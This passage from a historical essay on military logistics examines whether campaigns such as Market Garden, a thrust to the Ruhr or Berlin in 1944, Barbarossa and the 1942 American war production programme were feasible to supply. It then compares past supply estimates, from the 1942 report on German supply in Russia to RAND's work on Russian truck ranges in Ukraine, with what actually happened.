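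Eight American truck companies also helped, carrying about 650 tons a day from Bayeux to Brussels for the two American airborne divisions. The American supply organisation was then so short of trucks that it borrowed those of three infantry divisions for two weeks, according to *Forward Movements*, a chapter of the US Army's official supply history. Four more companies, which were to bring ammunition straight to the battle, arrived two days late. Some of their trucks were empty, and others held shells for the wrong type of howitzer.

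### Why Market Garden failed

The supply staffs did roughly what the plan asked of them. XXX Corps did not stop for lack of petrol, and the two American divisions took most of their bridges and held on. Martinez counts the airborne half of the operation as a success. That is a fair judgment of the transport crews' work but a generous one of the plan, since the Allies lost about 8,000 of the 10,000 men who went to Arnhem.

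Most of the causes of Market Garden's failure had little to do with supply. Two SS armoured divisions were refitting near Arnhem. MacDonald, in *The Decision To Launch Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, found that Eisenhower's intelligence staff mentioned before the landings that the divisions might be there, but too late to affect his decision. Four days before the attack, the British airborne headquarters estimated that the Germans had no more than 50 to 100 tanks in and around the Netherlands. The landing zones were too far from the Arnhem bridge for a large force to reach it by surprise, and the Germans still held the road bridge at Nijmegen when the British tanks arrived there. The weather was poor, though the airborne army later admitted it was no worse than planners should have expected.

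Two of the causes were logistical. The Arnhem force needed several lifts, which split it when it most needed numbers. Montgomery had also immobilised one of the two corps meant to advance beside XXX Corps so that he could use its trucks, so the shortage of transport may have made it easier for the Germans to cut the road. The plan was still feasible, but risky. XXX Corps carried enough for the distance and a few days' delay, but the division at Arnhem could not last if the tanks were late.

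Airborne operations reduced supplies to the rest of the front. When Allied headquarters withdrew transport aircraft to prepare an earlier drop at Tournai, which never took place, Bradley lost an average of 823 tons a day for six days, enough for about one and a quarter divisions. Market Garden interrupted his air supply again. MacDonald doubts that this stopped the American armies in mid-September, and points to the German border fortifications, rough country, tired troops and worn-out equipment. He also notes that by approving Market Garden, Eisenhower tacitly accepted a delay in opening the port of Antwerp.

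### What 19,000 tons a day paid for

Any plan to go beyond the Rhine had to start from what the armies were already receiving. The main authority, US Army historian Roland Ruppenthal, reports in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* that 12th Army Group planned on 650 tons per division per day. At that rate, 22 divisions would need 14,300 tons a day, but the army group put its needs for early October at 19,000 tons a day for that number of divisions.

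*Logistics Limitations As the Arbiter of Tactical Planning*, a chapter of Ruppenthal's official history, explains the difference. The exact total was 18,800 tons, which also covered the Ninth Air Force, which supported the armies, and the Advance Section, the forward branch of the supply organisation. Subtracting the divisions' share from each of the army group's three estimates leaves the same remainder.

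| Period (1944) | Divisions | Divisions' needs at 650 tons | Air force and Advance Section | Total (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | 22 | 14,300 | 4,500 | 18,800 |
| Late October | 25 | 16,250 | 4,500 | 20,750 |
| 1 November | 28 | 18,200 | 4,500 | 22,700 |

The 650 tons were for a "division slice", meaning the division and its share of the supporting artillery, engineers and other troops. The army group wanted 100,000 tons on top of these daily amounts to replace missing equipment and build up about three days' reserves.

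In September the Communications Zone, the American organisation that ran supply behind the armies, delivered an average of 8,000 to 10,000 tons a day to the forward areas, about half the October requirement. It expected to fall short of daily needs throughout October, and thought it would take about sixty days to build up substantial stocks.

Even the delivery figures were in dispute. For the nine days from 16 to 24 September, the Communications Zone reported that it had delivered 127,000 tons to the armies. The armies counted 84,000, of which their own trucks had fetched 23,000. Raymond Moses, the army group's supply chief, attributed much of the gap to 40,000 tons of stocks that the armies had left behind in their advance and that the Communications Zone had counted as delivered twice. By his count, the armies had received 550 tons per division per day instead of 650.

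Moses held that divisions needed 650 tons to fight effectively, but that figure was probably on the high side. Eisenhower's headquarters, known as SHAEF, used 560 tons for daily maintenance and another 280 where an army was to build up reserves. In the autumn its planners also repeatedly cut the army group's requests. Troops evidently could fight on 550 tons while putting off vehicle repairs, winter clothing and the replacement of worn-out equipment, which is possible for a few weeks but not for a winter.

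Landing more supplies in Normandy would not have helped, because the Americans were already landing just under 35,000 tons a day, more than the trucks and crews at the ports could clear. Over a hundred cargo ships were waiting to unload. *Forward Movements* identifies transport as the immediate limit, and adds that another port would have eased it only by shortening the route.

Antwerp would have done this better than any other port. The British captured it almost undamaged on 4 September, but German troops held the banks of the Scheldt, the nearly 100-kilometre estuary that connects it to the sea. In late September, planners expected the first cargoes no earlier than November. Ships could not use the port until 26 November.

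### Could the Allies have reached the Ruhr?

Montgomery's supporters have a good answer to these figures. They argue that the armies were on half rations because Eisenhower was supplying all of them, and that stopping some would have freed supplies and trucks for the others.

On 12 September, the American First Army, which was advancing beside the British, was receiving about 3,300 tons a day and Patton's Third Army about 2,500, a total of 5,800. First Army's nine divisions needed 5,850 tons a day at the full 650 tons per division. If Third Army had given up its entire share, First Army could have fought almost fully supplied where it stood.

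Supplies would have had to travel only a little further to reach the Rhine. MacDonald puts the Americans at most 40 miles (about 65 kilometres) from the river on 10 September, and the British at most 60. The American supply line was about 720 kilometres long, so another 65 kilometres would have lengthened each trip by 9 per cent. If trucks had carried everything, daily deliveries of 5,800 tons would have fallen to about 5,300, or some 590 tons for each of First Army's nine divisions. That is more than the American divisions got later in the month. The twelve divisions Montgomery had asked for would have been harder to supply. Allowing for the longer trip, the 7,000 tons a day that the two armies shared under the allocations of early September would have given each of twelve divisions about 535 tons at the Rhine.

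The British part of the force was easier to supply because it was smaller and its advance had brought it closer to the Channel ports, while Bradley's armies had moved away from the sea. By the end of September, Dieppe alone could handle 6,000 to 7,000 tons a day, enough for about ten divisions at the American rate. Miles Graham, who ran Montgomery's supply, maintained after the war that a deep thrust into Germany had been feasible from these ports.

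A rival plan lends some indirect support to the idea that the Allies could have supplied a thrust to the Ruhr. In late August SHAEF examined a proposal to send ten or twelve divisions under Patton across the Rhine, possibly as far as Frankfurt, which is further from Normandy than the Ruhr is. The other American armies would have had to stand still, the British to stop at the Seine or shortly beyond it, and bombers to carry supplies. In *Logistics Limitations As the Arbiter of Tactical Planning*, Ruppenthal accepts that this was logistically feasible, but objects that Frankfurt was not a vital objective and that the long, open flanks would have invited attack. The first objection does not apply to the Ruhr, which was a vital objective, but a thrust there would also have had open flanks.

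On this evidence, the Allies could have supplied nine or ten American divisions and the British Second Army as far as the Ruhr, with risk. Bradley made a similar estimate of the total. He told Patton on 23 September that guaranteed deliveries could support an attack by one American army if all the others went over to the defensive.

The calculation favours Montgomery in some ways. It allots Patton's halted divisions only what their own trucks could fetch, although a single thrust would have needed those trucks too. It also ignores the enemy. On 12 September both American armies reported that they had enough ammunition and petrol to reach the Rhine, but German resistance stiffened within days and kept them from getting there. For a single thrust to succeed, Eisenhower would probably have had to choose the Ruhr in late August, while the Germans were still retreating.

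The force would also have needed supplies once it arrived. SHAEF had concluded that, for the time being, it could supply troops no farther than the Ruhr. If Germany had fought on, the troops would have faced the autumn on the far side of a major river, with Antwerp still closed. Eisenhower warned on 13 September that a week or ten days of bad weather in the Channel would paralyse his armies even where they were.

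Several German generals, including Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded in the west, said later that a strong thrust past Aachen into the Ruhr would have ended the war. They knew how weak their own front was, but not how well supplied the Allies were. Montgomery's defenders can also cite *War of the accountants* (van Creveld, 2023), which points out that the amount of preparation behind a campaign has had no very clear connection with its success. In 1805 Napoleon obtained fewer than half the wagons he wanted and still won one of his greatest victories. The Allies themselves had pursued the Germans well beyond what their supply staffs thought possible. Ruppenthal replies that they did this by stripping divisions of trucks and neglecting repairs, and could not keep that up.

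### The SHAEF study of a thrust to Berlin

SHAEF's supply staff studied the Berlin plan in early September and concluded that the Allies could carry it out, on certain conditions. Of the three British and two American corps taking part, one British corps would head for Bremen and Hamburg, one American corps for Frankfurt and Magdeburg, and the other three for Berlin. The force needed the equivalent of 489 truck companies. The Allies had 347, so they were 142 short.

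On paper, the staff found more than enough transport to fill the gap. Aircraft carrying 2,000 tons a day would do the work of 60 truck companies, and taking trucks from other divisions would provide another 181. These additions would bring the total to 588, or 99 more than the plan required. But the plan would have left ten American divisions without transport and twelve more inactive. The Americans could have supported only three divisions as far forward as Berlin, and those on reduced supplies.

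The allowance for each truck looks reasonable. If 60 companies were worth 2,000 tons a day, the staff expected each company to deliver about 33 tons. The companies on the Bayeux to Brussels route averaged about 81, though over a much shorter distance. The study's weaker assumptions were that the main forces of both army groups would be on the Rhine by 15 September, and that Antwerp would by then be landing 1,500 tons a day.

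Antwerp opened ten weeks after that date. The delay alone might not have made the plan fail, because about 19 companies could have hauled 1,500 tons a day from Normandy to Brussels instead, and the surplus on paper would have covered them. But that surplus was doubtful, since air supply had repeatedly fallen short of its predicted capacity and 5,750 vehicles needed major repairs by the end of September. The failure to reach the Rhine was a worse problem, because the armies would have had to fight their way there first, using up ammunition, trucks and time that the study had reserved for the advance beyond it. Ruppenthal judges the operation "quite infeasible".

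Graham's argument about the Channel ports does not show that the Allies could have supplied a drive on Berlin. The British had calculated that these ports could land enough to support 21st Army Group all the way there, and they may have been right, but the supplies also had to get from the ports to the troops. Eisenhower told Montgomery on 10 September that he could not maintain a large enough force to reach Berlin without railway bridges over the Rhine. Without them, the railhead would have stayed on the west bank while trucks covered a growing distance through enemy country. Montgomery's chief of staff, Freddie de Guingand, wrote after the war that he had opposed the plan, partly on supply grounds.

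The remaining hope was that Germany would collapse. If it had, a few divisions on short rations could have driven to Berlin, and the shortage of ammunition would hardly have mattered. Eisenhower did not expect a collapse. In August he told reporters that Hitler knew he would be hanged if he lost, and would fight to the bitter end. The thrust to Berlin was impossible in September 1944 against an enemy that was still fighting.

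A drive on to Berlin might have become possible later. At the end of November, as Antwerp opened, SHAEF's planners expected for the first time that the supply lines would easily meet the armies' approved needs, with about 5,400 tons a day to spare in the first half of December. They proposed to build up reserves with the surplus. The Germans had also had three months to recover, and on 16 December they attacked through the Ardennes.

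## Did planners know beforehand, and did the figures change the plan?

Eisenhower refused the drive on Berlin partly because he did not believe he could supply it. Other leaders have heard similar warnings and gone ahead, or changed only part of the plan. German staff officers worked on the supply problem before the invasions of 1914 and 1941. American economists compared the 1942 war programme with what the whole country could produce. In 1978 the US government rehearsed sending an army to Europe and found that much of the army's ammunition and equipment would arrive too late.

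### Groener's study and Moltke's trucks

The younger Moltke took supply more seriously than Schlieffen had. After he became chief of the General Staff in 1906, he ordered his supply exercises and Groener's study of how to move and supply the armies under Schlieffen's plan. According to Petersen, the exercises confirmed what Moltke already suspected. Petersen writes only that the study "presumably" made Moltke aware that the plan had little chance of success.

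Groener's later writings cast doubt on that. After the war he was among the retired officers who claimed that Schlieffen had left a nearly infallible plan and Moltke had failed to carry it out. He could hardly have believed this if his own study had found the plan unworkable. But he had a motive to forget such a finding, because he had helped Moltke decide to stay out of the Netherlands, a decision that made the supply problem worse. It is therefore uncertain how clear a warning Moltke received.

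Moltke acted on what he learned. Besides adding the motor companies, he promoted technical training for officers and, by Petersen's account, set up a supply system where none had existed. Petersen cites the historian Peter Paret's view that the armies reached the Marne only because of these preparations. But Moltke did not shorten the march to fit what his wagons and trucks could carry. He also decided to stay out of the Netherlands, arguing in 1911 that a hostile Holland behind the advancing armies would be dangerous. As a result, the Germans had to capture Liège before the main advance could begin.

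### Wagner's estimate for Barbarossa

In November 1940, seven months before the invasion of the Soviet Union, Eduard Wagner, Quartermaster-General of the German army, estimated what supplies he could provide for it. Histories of the campaign usually report that he could provide food and ammunition for about twenty days and fuel for an advance of 700 to 800 kilometres, which was not enough to reach Moscow, about 1,000 kilometres from the border. The armies would then have to halt while trucks restocked the forward depots and railway troops converted the Soviet tracks, which were about 9 centimetres wider, to the German gauge.

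To stay within both limits, the army had to cover 700 to 800 kilometres in twenty days, or 35 to 40 kilometres a day, nearly twice the pace of Kluck's First Army in 1914. Tanks and motorised infantry could keep up that pace for a while, but most German divisions still marched on foot and used horses to pull their guns and wagons.

Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff, received the estimate, and his planners accepted it. Hitler's directive of December 1940 required the army to destroy the bulk of the Soviet forces in the west of the country and prevent them from withdrawing into the interior. The planners dealt with the estimate by assuming the army would do this before or around the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, roughly 500 kilometres from the border and well inside Wagner's limit. They thought only remnants would be left beyond the rivers, and that a smaller force supplied by rail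 could handle them.

German troops reached Smolensk, about two-thirds of the way to Moscow, in mid-July 1941. The Red Army had lost enormous numbers of men but kept raising new divisions. The main attack on Moscow did not begin until the start of October because of supply problems, Soviet counter-attacks, and Hitler's decision to send the tanks south to Kiev first. In late November Wagner told Halder that the army was at the end of its resources in men and material.

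### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In the American case, planners tested a whole economy rather than a single line of communication. In January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board, a civilian agency, to direct industry's part in the war, and put Donald Nelson, a Sears, Roebuck executive, in charge. The Board's Planning Committee was responsible for foreseeing where the production programme would break down, and did not manage factories or contracts itself. Robert Nathan, an economist, chaired the committee, and Simon Kuznets ran its research section.

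The two men had already worked together on the first official estimates of American national income, which is roughly what a country earns in a year by producing goods and services. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013) describes how Nathan put this work to military use in 1940. A seventh of the labour force was still unemployed and many factories were running below capacity, so he first estimated what the country would produce at full employment. He concluded that the military could take 45 per cent of that output. He then looked for the level of output at which steel, aluminium or copper would run short.

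The same approach lay behind the analysis that Nathan presented at the committee's first meeting on 20 February 1942, as the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record. It went in four steps:

1. Estimate national income for each year. This came to $105–110 billion for 1942 and about $125 billion for 1943.
2. Translate the war programme into dollars, raw materials and workers.
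3. Decide how much of the total could go to munitions and war construction. The answer was $40 billion in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943.
4. Compare those ceilings with what the armed services and other agencies were asking for.

The requests kept growing. In December 1941 the plans for 1942 came to $35 billion, which was under the ceiling and included the needs of an army of 3.6 million men. By February they had reached $47 billion. Nelson knew that this exceeded the estimate but decided that industry should try to meet the higher goal anyway. By mid-March the plans had grown to $62.6 billion for 1942 and $110.1 billion for 1943.

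Pay and food for the forces added about $10 billion to this in 1943. The services' programme for that year would have taken about $120 billion of a national income of $125 billion, or 96 per cent. This would have left 4 per cent to feed, clothe and house the civilians who made the weapons. Under the committee's ceiling, the war would have taken 56 per cent of national income.

| Committee's report | Year of production | Feasible ($ billion) | Stated objectives ($ billion) | Excess over feasible |
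|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | 40 | 62.6 | 56% |
| March 1942 | 1943 | 60 | 110.1 | 84% |
| September 1942 | 1942 | 45–47 | 55 | 17–22% |
| September 1942 | 1943 | 75–80 | 97, with the unfinished part of 1942 | 21–29% |

On 17 March Nathan and the Board's chief statistician, Stacy May, told Nelson that the objectives "seem wholly impossible" and asked him to cut them to the feasible levels. They offered a list of cuts as a starting point but admitted they could not defend it item by item. The list reduced the Army's guns, tanks and ammunition for 1942 from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion and left aircraft untouched.

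Nathan and May objected to what trying to meet the targets would do to production, rather than to the expected shortfall itself. Factories cannot increase the output of every part at the same rate, so each contractor makes what it can get materials for. The country ends up with new plants without steel, half-finished goods that cannot be completed and finished goods that cannot be shipped. Shipping was already a serious limit. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, assumed that each soldier sent overseas needed at least 10 tons of cargo space, or 10 million tons for a million soldiers.

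The committee was less strict about aircraft. It did not believe industry could build the 60,000 planes Roosevelt had promised in 1942. But ten days after calling the whole programme impossible, it advised Nelson to keep the target "at least for psychological reasons", with a different mix of aircraft.

Little changed over the summer. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, reports that demand used up the economy's remaining slack between the spring and autumn. Scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had not arrived.

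Kuznets then produced a much fuller analysis, which the committee sent to Nelson in September. He based it mainly on how fast production had been rising and could reasonably be expected to rise. He thought no single shortage proved the case, because a shortage of materials was often a shortage of components, and fixing one shortage would expose another. The figures for materials still supported the case. Stated needs for copper exceeded supply by about 20 per cent over the eighteen months to the end of 1943, and steel would fall 11 per cent short in the last quarter of 1942.

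Kuznets also found, as Nathan and May had predicted, that output was well ahead of schedule for some easy items and well behind for many of the harder ones. He conceded that unattainable targets could be useful, since they encouraged effort and squeezed civilian production. They would do no harm if the government knew which items mattered most and controlled production tightly enough to keep everything in proportion. But it could do neither, because the programme was only "a set of claims" from separate agencies. He wanted a single council to settle strategy, production and the burden on civilians together.

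Somervell was furious. He argued that the figures were unreliable and that economists should not judge military needs. *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the Hoover Institution's review of the leading recent book on the dispute, notes that Somervell urged the Board to reject and suppress the findings. The book takes its title from his memorandum.

Part of the quarrel was about who would run the war economy. HistoryNet reports that Somervell saw civilian control of mobilisation as a plot by "leftists to take over the country". Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, was nearly as critical of his own side. He wrote of the long fight over allocating materials: "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling."

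Despite his tone, Somervell admitted that industry would probably reach the 1942 objectives three months late, but he objected that changing them would mean recalculating the Army's whole supply programme. Blaisdell replied that scheduling for a three-month delay would amount to admitting that the objectives were too high. Kuznets saw scheduling for a delay as a way out. The Board could either cut the objectives for 1943 or keep them and schedule production to finish later. He thought the second method would work equally well and meet less resistance.

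The Board took up the report on 6 October and voted a week later to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff that their total programme could not be achieved. On 19 October Nelson informed them that capacity for 1943 was about $75 billion, against requirements of $92 billion, or $97 billion with the shortfall from 1942. He asked them which deliveries they could best postpone to 1944. In late November the Joint Chiefs replied with a programme of about $80 billion.

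The cuts fell unevenly. Kuznets had calculated that if aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies were not cut, they would take $49 billion of the $75 billion, and everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. The Planning Committee therefore told the Board to stress the need for a smaller ground army. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) traces a key decision about the size of the forces to the dispute.

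The settlement also included the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the Board gave each agency a fixed quantity of scarce metals to divide among its contractors. HistoryNet credits the settlement with averting a potentially crippling defect in mobilisation, but doubts that any number of mistakes could have completely stopped the rise in output. The benefit is hard to measure. Nathan expected the plan to have little effect on the results for 1943, because it would start only in the second quarter and metal took months to become weapons. Still, the government did change its programme because of a feasibility analysis, seven months after receiving the first version.

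### Nifty Nugget, 1978

In October 1978 the United States held Nifty Nugget, a 21-day exercise to test its plans for a sudden conventional war in Europe. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness* describes it as a command post exercise, which involved headquarters staffs and leaders but moved no troops. A civilian exercise, REX-78, ran alongside it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Power Projection Shortfall*, 24 military organisations and 30 civilian agencies took part in the first full-scale simulated mobilisation for thirty years.

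In the scenario, 400,000 troops went to Europe. They ran out of artillery shells and tank rounds, and when the exercise ended many of their supplies were still crossing the Atlantic or waiting in American ports. The magazine reports that all 400,000 died within the first few weeks. USTRANSCOM, the US military's transport command, also gives 400,000, but as a computed number of "casualties". The figure came from a simulation, and the findings about transport are more useful. No single command could direct aircraft, ships and land transport together, and some of the services' data systems could not work with one another.

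In 1979 the Joint Chiefs set up a Joint Deployment Agency to coordinate movements. It lacked authority over the separate transport commands, and in 1987 the Pentagon created USTRANSCOM to bring them under one commander. Two years later, defence officials were still trying to fix the transport shortcomings that the exercise had exposed.

These reforms had other causes besides Nifty Nugget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* traces draft registration, new attention to airlift and sealift, and mobilisation exercises every two years to the exercise, but also to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, both in 1979. The exercise had revealed the shortage of transport, and those crises gave politicians a reason to pay for more.

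The timing also made the failure easier for officials to admit, because nobody had promised voters a particular result or committed an army to the plan. Katherine Kuzminski, who led a later report on mobilisation, told Military Times (*What is Nifty Nugget*, 2025) that people called Nifty Nugget a total failure at the time, but "as an exercise, it was not a failure". The annual defence bill revived the exercise in December 2025.

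### Why infeasible plans survive

Leaders often choose an objective first and ask for the supply calculation afterwards. By then they have a promise to keep, and officials have begun to sign contracts. Roosevelt announced his aircraft target on 6 January 1942, and the Planning Committee did not give its opinion of it until 27 March. Nathan pressed Nelson to act quickly that month because procurement officers were under great pressure to commit newly voted money, and every new plant they ordered would make the programme harder to cut. Groener's study also came afterwards, since Moltke already had Schlieffen's plan when he asked how to supply it.

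The planners of Barbarossa had their supply estimate early, but they went ahead because they expected to win before the supplies ran out. Wagner could calculate how much fuel the army would need, but he had no similar way to estimate when the Red Army would collapse. Expecting a quick victory did not seem absurd in 1940, since France had just fallen in six weeks, but the whole plan depended on it. If the Red Army kept fighting, the Germans would face a stronger enemy than planned at the distance where their supplies ran out.

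Germany did have a plan before 1914 that its army could supply. The elder Moltke, who led the General Staff two chiefs before Schlieffen, had intended to defend against France and attack in Russian Poland alongside the Austrians. But he expected a long war, and told the Reichstag in 1890 that no single campaign could completely crush any of the great powers. Schlieffen thought Germany could not win a long war on two fronts. Anyone who agreed with him would expect the feasible plan to lead to slow defeat, and could see a gamble on supply as the better choice. The other option was to avoid the war, but that decision was not the General Staff's to make.

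Political commitments also kept some American targets in place after the Board had accepted the figures. In October 1942 an aircraft planning committee estimated capacity for 1943 at about 107,000 planes, with perhaps 5,000 more from new factories, but it recommended keeping the President's target of 125,000.

Nifty Nugget suggests a further reason. Each organisation's plan can look workable when nobody has added the plans together. In 1978 each armed service controlled part of the transport, and no full-scale exercise had tested the whole system for a generation. The same problem affected the separate claims in 1942 before Kuznets added them up.

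But leaders sometimes have good reason to think an estimate is too cautious. The Planning Committee's ceiling for 1943 rose from $60 billion in March 1942 to between $75 billion and $80 billion in September, though higher prices may explain part of the increase. In May 1942 its consultant Mordecai Ezekiel warned that shipyards would probably complete only 6 to 6.5 million tons of merchant ships that year if deliveries of steel and machinery kept falling short. He thought the yards could still reach the President's target of 8 million tons with a determined effort, and they delivered about that much.

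Somervell therefore had reason to doubt the ceiling. In March, an error in the ceiling could not have made his programme feasible, because even the highest later estimate was $30 billion below the $110 billion that the services and other agencies wanted. By September the gap was much smaller, about the size of the committee's own revision, so his doubts deserved more weight. But he had less time to prove the committee wrong. The Board noted in October that the factories needed to make power plant and other essential equipment for so large a programme could not be ready in time.

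## How accurate have logistics estimates been?

Somervell's complaint about unreliable figures could apply to almost any logistics estimate, since a staff can calculate a shortfall to the nearest ton and still be badly wrong. A long history of calculating supply needs doesn't prove that the results were accurate, although the Dupuy Institute's *Logistics in Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2017) holds that these needs can be calculated reliably because armies were doing it before they had formal staffs. Comparing an estimate with what happened is a better test, and enough evidence survives to do that in a few cases.

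### The American report on German supply in Russia

In the winter of 1941–42, American officials wanted to know whether Germany could defeat the Soviet Union in the spring, before the United States was ready to fight. If transport had held the Germans back in 1941, it would hold them back more as they advanced deeper into Soviet territory. The Research and Analysis Branch of the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a new intelligence agency, studied the question and issued a 166-page report, *The German Supply Problem on the Eastern Front*, on 25 March 1942.

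The analysts had very little to work with. They reconstructed the campaign day by day and division by division from the *New York Times*, and nobody in Army Ordnance could tell them how much ammunition different kinds of fighting used. CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*, written about twenty years later, describes how they built up their figures:

1. They split the campaign into eight periods and three sectors, sorted the action into seven types, from "inactive" to "heavy fighting", and counted the days that each kind of division spent on each.
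2. They estimated what a division used on each of those days. For an infantry division in heavy fighting they arrived at 1,364 short tons (of 2,000 pounds), including 1,145 tons of ammunition. They based the ammunition figure on the number of rounds an American weapon fired on an average day of combat.
3. They counted the railway lines. Six double-track lines could each take 45 trains a day as far as the major bases, such as Smolensk, and four single-track lines could each take 15. That made 330 trains, or 275 after subtracting those that carried troops, wounded men and soldiers on leave.
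4. They multiplied by 384 tons of supplies per train, which gave about 106,000 tons a day.
5. They compared this with the need in each period, and checked whether trucks could have covered the gaps.

By this estimate, the railways fell short at the major bases twice, first in late July, when the armies needed 131,000 tons a day and the nine lines then open could bring 100,000. Closer to the front, they fell short in every period. Filling the largest gap there would have taken 10,683 five-ton trucks, about 62 per cent of those the analysts thought the Germans had. The analysts concluded that the Germans had suffered temporary and local shortages in 1941 but no general one, and that the armies were building up supplies for the next push during quiet spells at the front.

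The CIA article checks these figures mainly against the diary that Halder kept as the German army's chief of staff.

| Quantity | 1942 report | Halder's diary | Report ÷ diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| German divisions at the start | 195 | 141 | 1.4 |
| Tanks in a panzer division | 430 | 210 | 2.0 |
| Ammunition, whole front, August (tons a day) | 66,082 | 8,220 | 8.0 |
| Ammunition, northern sector, August (tons a day) | 920 | 2,590–2,960 | about 0.3 |
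| Fuel, late September (tons a day) | 6,525 | 11,100 | 0.6 |
| Supplies per train (tons) | 384 | 370 | 1.04 |
| Supply trains a day, September | 275 | 59 | 4.7 |

The analysts were close on the load of a train, which they could take from ordinary railway experience. Their least accurate estimate was for ammunition, where they had to guess how hard each division was fighting and then apply American rates of fire. By late November the German armies had fallen to about half their original combat strength and so fired fewer shells, but the analysts had assumed that the Germans replaced losses of men and equipment as they occurred.

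The analysts probably went wrong on transport by counting tracks. They calculated that 1,000 crews could convert all 25,000 kilometres of captured line to the German gauge in twenty days, and concluded that the difference in gauge had caused no delay. They also found that occupied Europe had plenty of freight cars. But both gauges were still in use in December, and German cars could not run on unconverted track. In early August, Halder blamed the poor rail service mainly on the shortage of Soviet rolling stock, especially locomotives.

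### Why the verdict survived

A feasibility analysis depends on the ratio of need to capacity. The analysts had overestimated both by a factor of four or five, so their ratio was much more accurate than either figure. They estimated that in late July the railways could bring about three-quarters of what the armies needed. Halder recorded that 30 to 40 trains a day were arriving then, and on 7 August he wrote that the number should rise to 58. By his figures, the armies were getting between 50 and 70 per cent of what they needed. By 11 September, 59 trains a day were arriving, and he stopped worrying about rail deliveries for a time.

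Some of this was luck, but probably not all, because the analysts already knew that the Germans had reached the outskirts of Moscow. If they had found a capacity of 59 trains and a need for 275, they would have realized that an army so short of supplies could not have got that far, and looked for the mistake. Knowing the outcome can help analysts get the ratio of capacity to need roughly right, but it doesn't show them how large either number should be.

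Correcting only one of the two errors would have made the report's conclusion less accurate. Within a few months American analysts cut their estimates of ammunition use by about 60 per cent. Applied to the August figures, that cut would have reduced the total need from about 100,000 tons a day to about 60,000, while the capacity figure stayed at 100,000. The report would then have shown a German surplus of about 40,000 tons a day, and its ammunition figure would still have been three times too high.

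The absolute numbers also matter for choosing bombing targets, which studies that followed this one helped the Allies to do. A planner who thought the Germans were running 275 trains a day would have badly misjudged how many to stop.

For 1942, the analysts calculated from weather records that the Germans could attack in the south from early or mid-April, at Moscow from 24 April and around Leningrad from 9 May. They added that a poor build-up over the winter might delay or weaken these attacks, especially in the north and centre. The southern offensives began about a month after the earliest dates, and the Germans launched no major ones elsewhere. The analysts had given a reason to expect this but had not predicted it.

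### Overlord's timetable

The planners of Overlord, the invasion of Normandy, erred towards caution. They drew phase lines on the map to show where they expected the front to be by given days after the landing on 6 June 1944. They expected the Allies to reach the Seine on day 90 and the Germans to make a stand there. They thought they could support no more than twelve American divisions at the river by then. The armies would pause for at least a month, and those twelve divisions would begin to attack beyond the Seine around day 120. Even so, the planners believed they had no margin of safety.

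Ruppenthal compares this timetable with events. On day 49, in late July, the Americans were still on the line planned for day 20, 29 days behind schedule. They broke out of Normandy and reached the Seine on day 79. By day 90 the Allies were supporting sixteen American divisions 150 miles (about 240 kilometres) beyond the river. On day 98 the front stood on the line planned for day 350, 252 days ahead of schedule. In the 19 days after reaching the Seine, the armies had made an advance that was planned to take 260 days.

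Most of that error came from not foreseeing the German collapse in August, which no supply staff could have calculated. The estimate of how many divisions the Allies could support was less wrong than it looks. Sixteen divisions were a third more than planned, and much further forward, but the armies had used up their operational reserves by the time they reached the Seine, and beyond it the trucks could not deliver even their daily needs. *Retrospect*, the last chapter of Ruppenthal's official history, lists the consequences of the pursuit: worn-out trucks, neglected ports, no proper system of depots, and a supply organisation that took several months to recover.

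The twelve-division figure was an estimate of what the Allies could sustain, so a three-week advance on short supplies does not refute it. But a commander who treated it as a limit would have stopped at the Seine and given the Germans a month to recover. Ruppenthal thought the decision to continue the advance was right.

He also says that work rates, such as the labour and materials needed to rebuild a given length of quay, "served admirably well", but that assumptions about how the fighting would go did not. Planners had to order most supplies 18 to 24 months ahead, when they had only the vaguest idea of the operation. When the railways recovered in November, the bottleneck moved to the forward depots, which could not take in everything the trains brought.

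### A forecast made before the event

Alex Vershinin, an American officer who had run experiments at the US Army's Sustainment Battle Lab, published *Feeding the Bear* in War on the Rocks in 2021, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian army depends on railways more than any other army in Europe, and Vershinin estimated how far beyond them its trucks could supply an offensive. *Feeding the Bear* is mostly about a possible attack on the Baltic states or Poland, with only a short passage on Ukraine.

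His method, which he called "simple beer math", assumed that a truck averages 45 miles an hour, takes an hour to load and another to unload, and works twelve hours a day. Such a truck can make three trips a day to troops 45 miles away, two at 90 miles (145 kilometres) and one at 180. If an army has just enough trucks to supply troops at 45 miles, they receive a third less at 90 miles and two-thirds less at 180. He concluded that the Russians could not meet their needs more than 90 miles beyond their supply dumps, and would have to pause there. In a blog post that December, *Gap Week* (2021), a historian wrote that the article had "a clearly valid point" but was reluctant to stake the Baltic's security on it.

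That caution was reasonable, because Vershinin had worked out only half of the comparison. He showed that a single volley from all the rocket launchers in a Russian army would take 56 to 90 truckloads to replace, or about half the general cargo trucks in its supply brigade. He said most of the army's other needs were harder to estimate. The 90-mile limit was therefore an informed judgment rather than a figure derived from a total.

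After the invasion of Ukraine, Martin, Barnett and McCarthy (2023) calculated how far from its depots a Russian army could be supplied, in *Russian Logistics and Sustainment Failures in the Ukraine Conflict*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They estimated that an army of 20,500 soldiers would need 4,350 tons of supplies a day, based on 200 kilograms per soldier plus 250 tons for heavy artillery use. Its supply brigade could carry 1,870 tons at a time. Using Vershinin's figures for speed and hours, they found that the brigade could sustain the army up to 60 to 70 miles from its depots. They judged the invasion plan "barely executable in the best of conditions".

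The result depends heavily on how long the drivers work. The formula behind it is:

range = (hours worked × tons per lift ÷ tons needed − 2) × 22.5 miles

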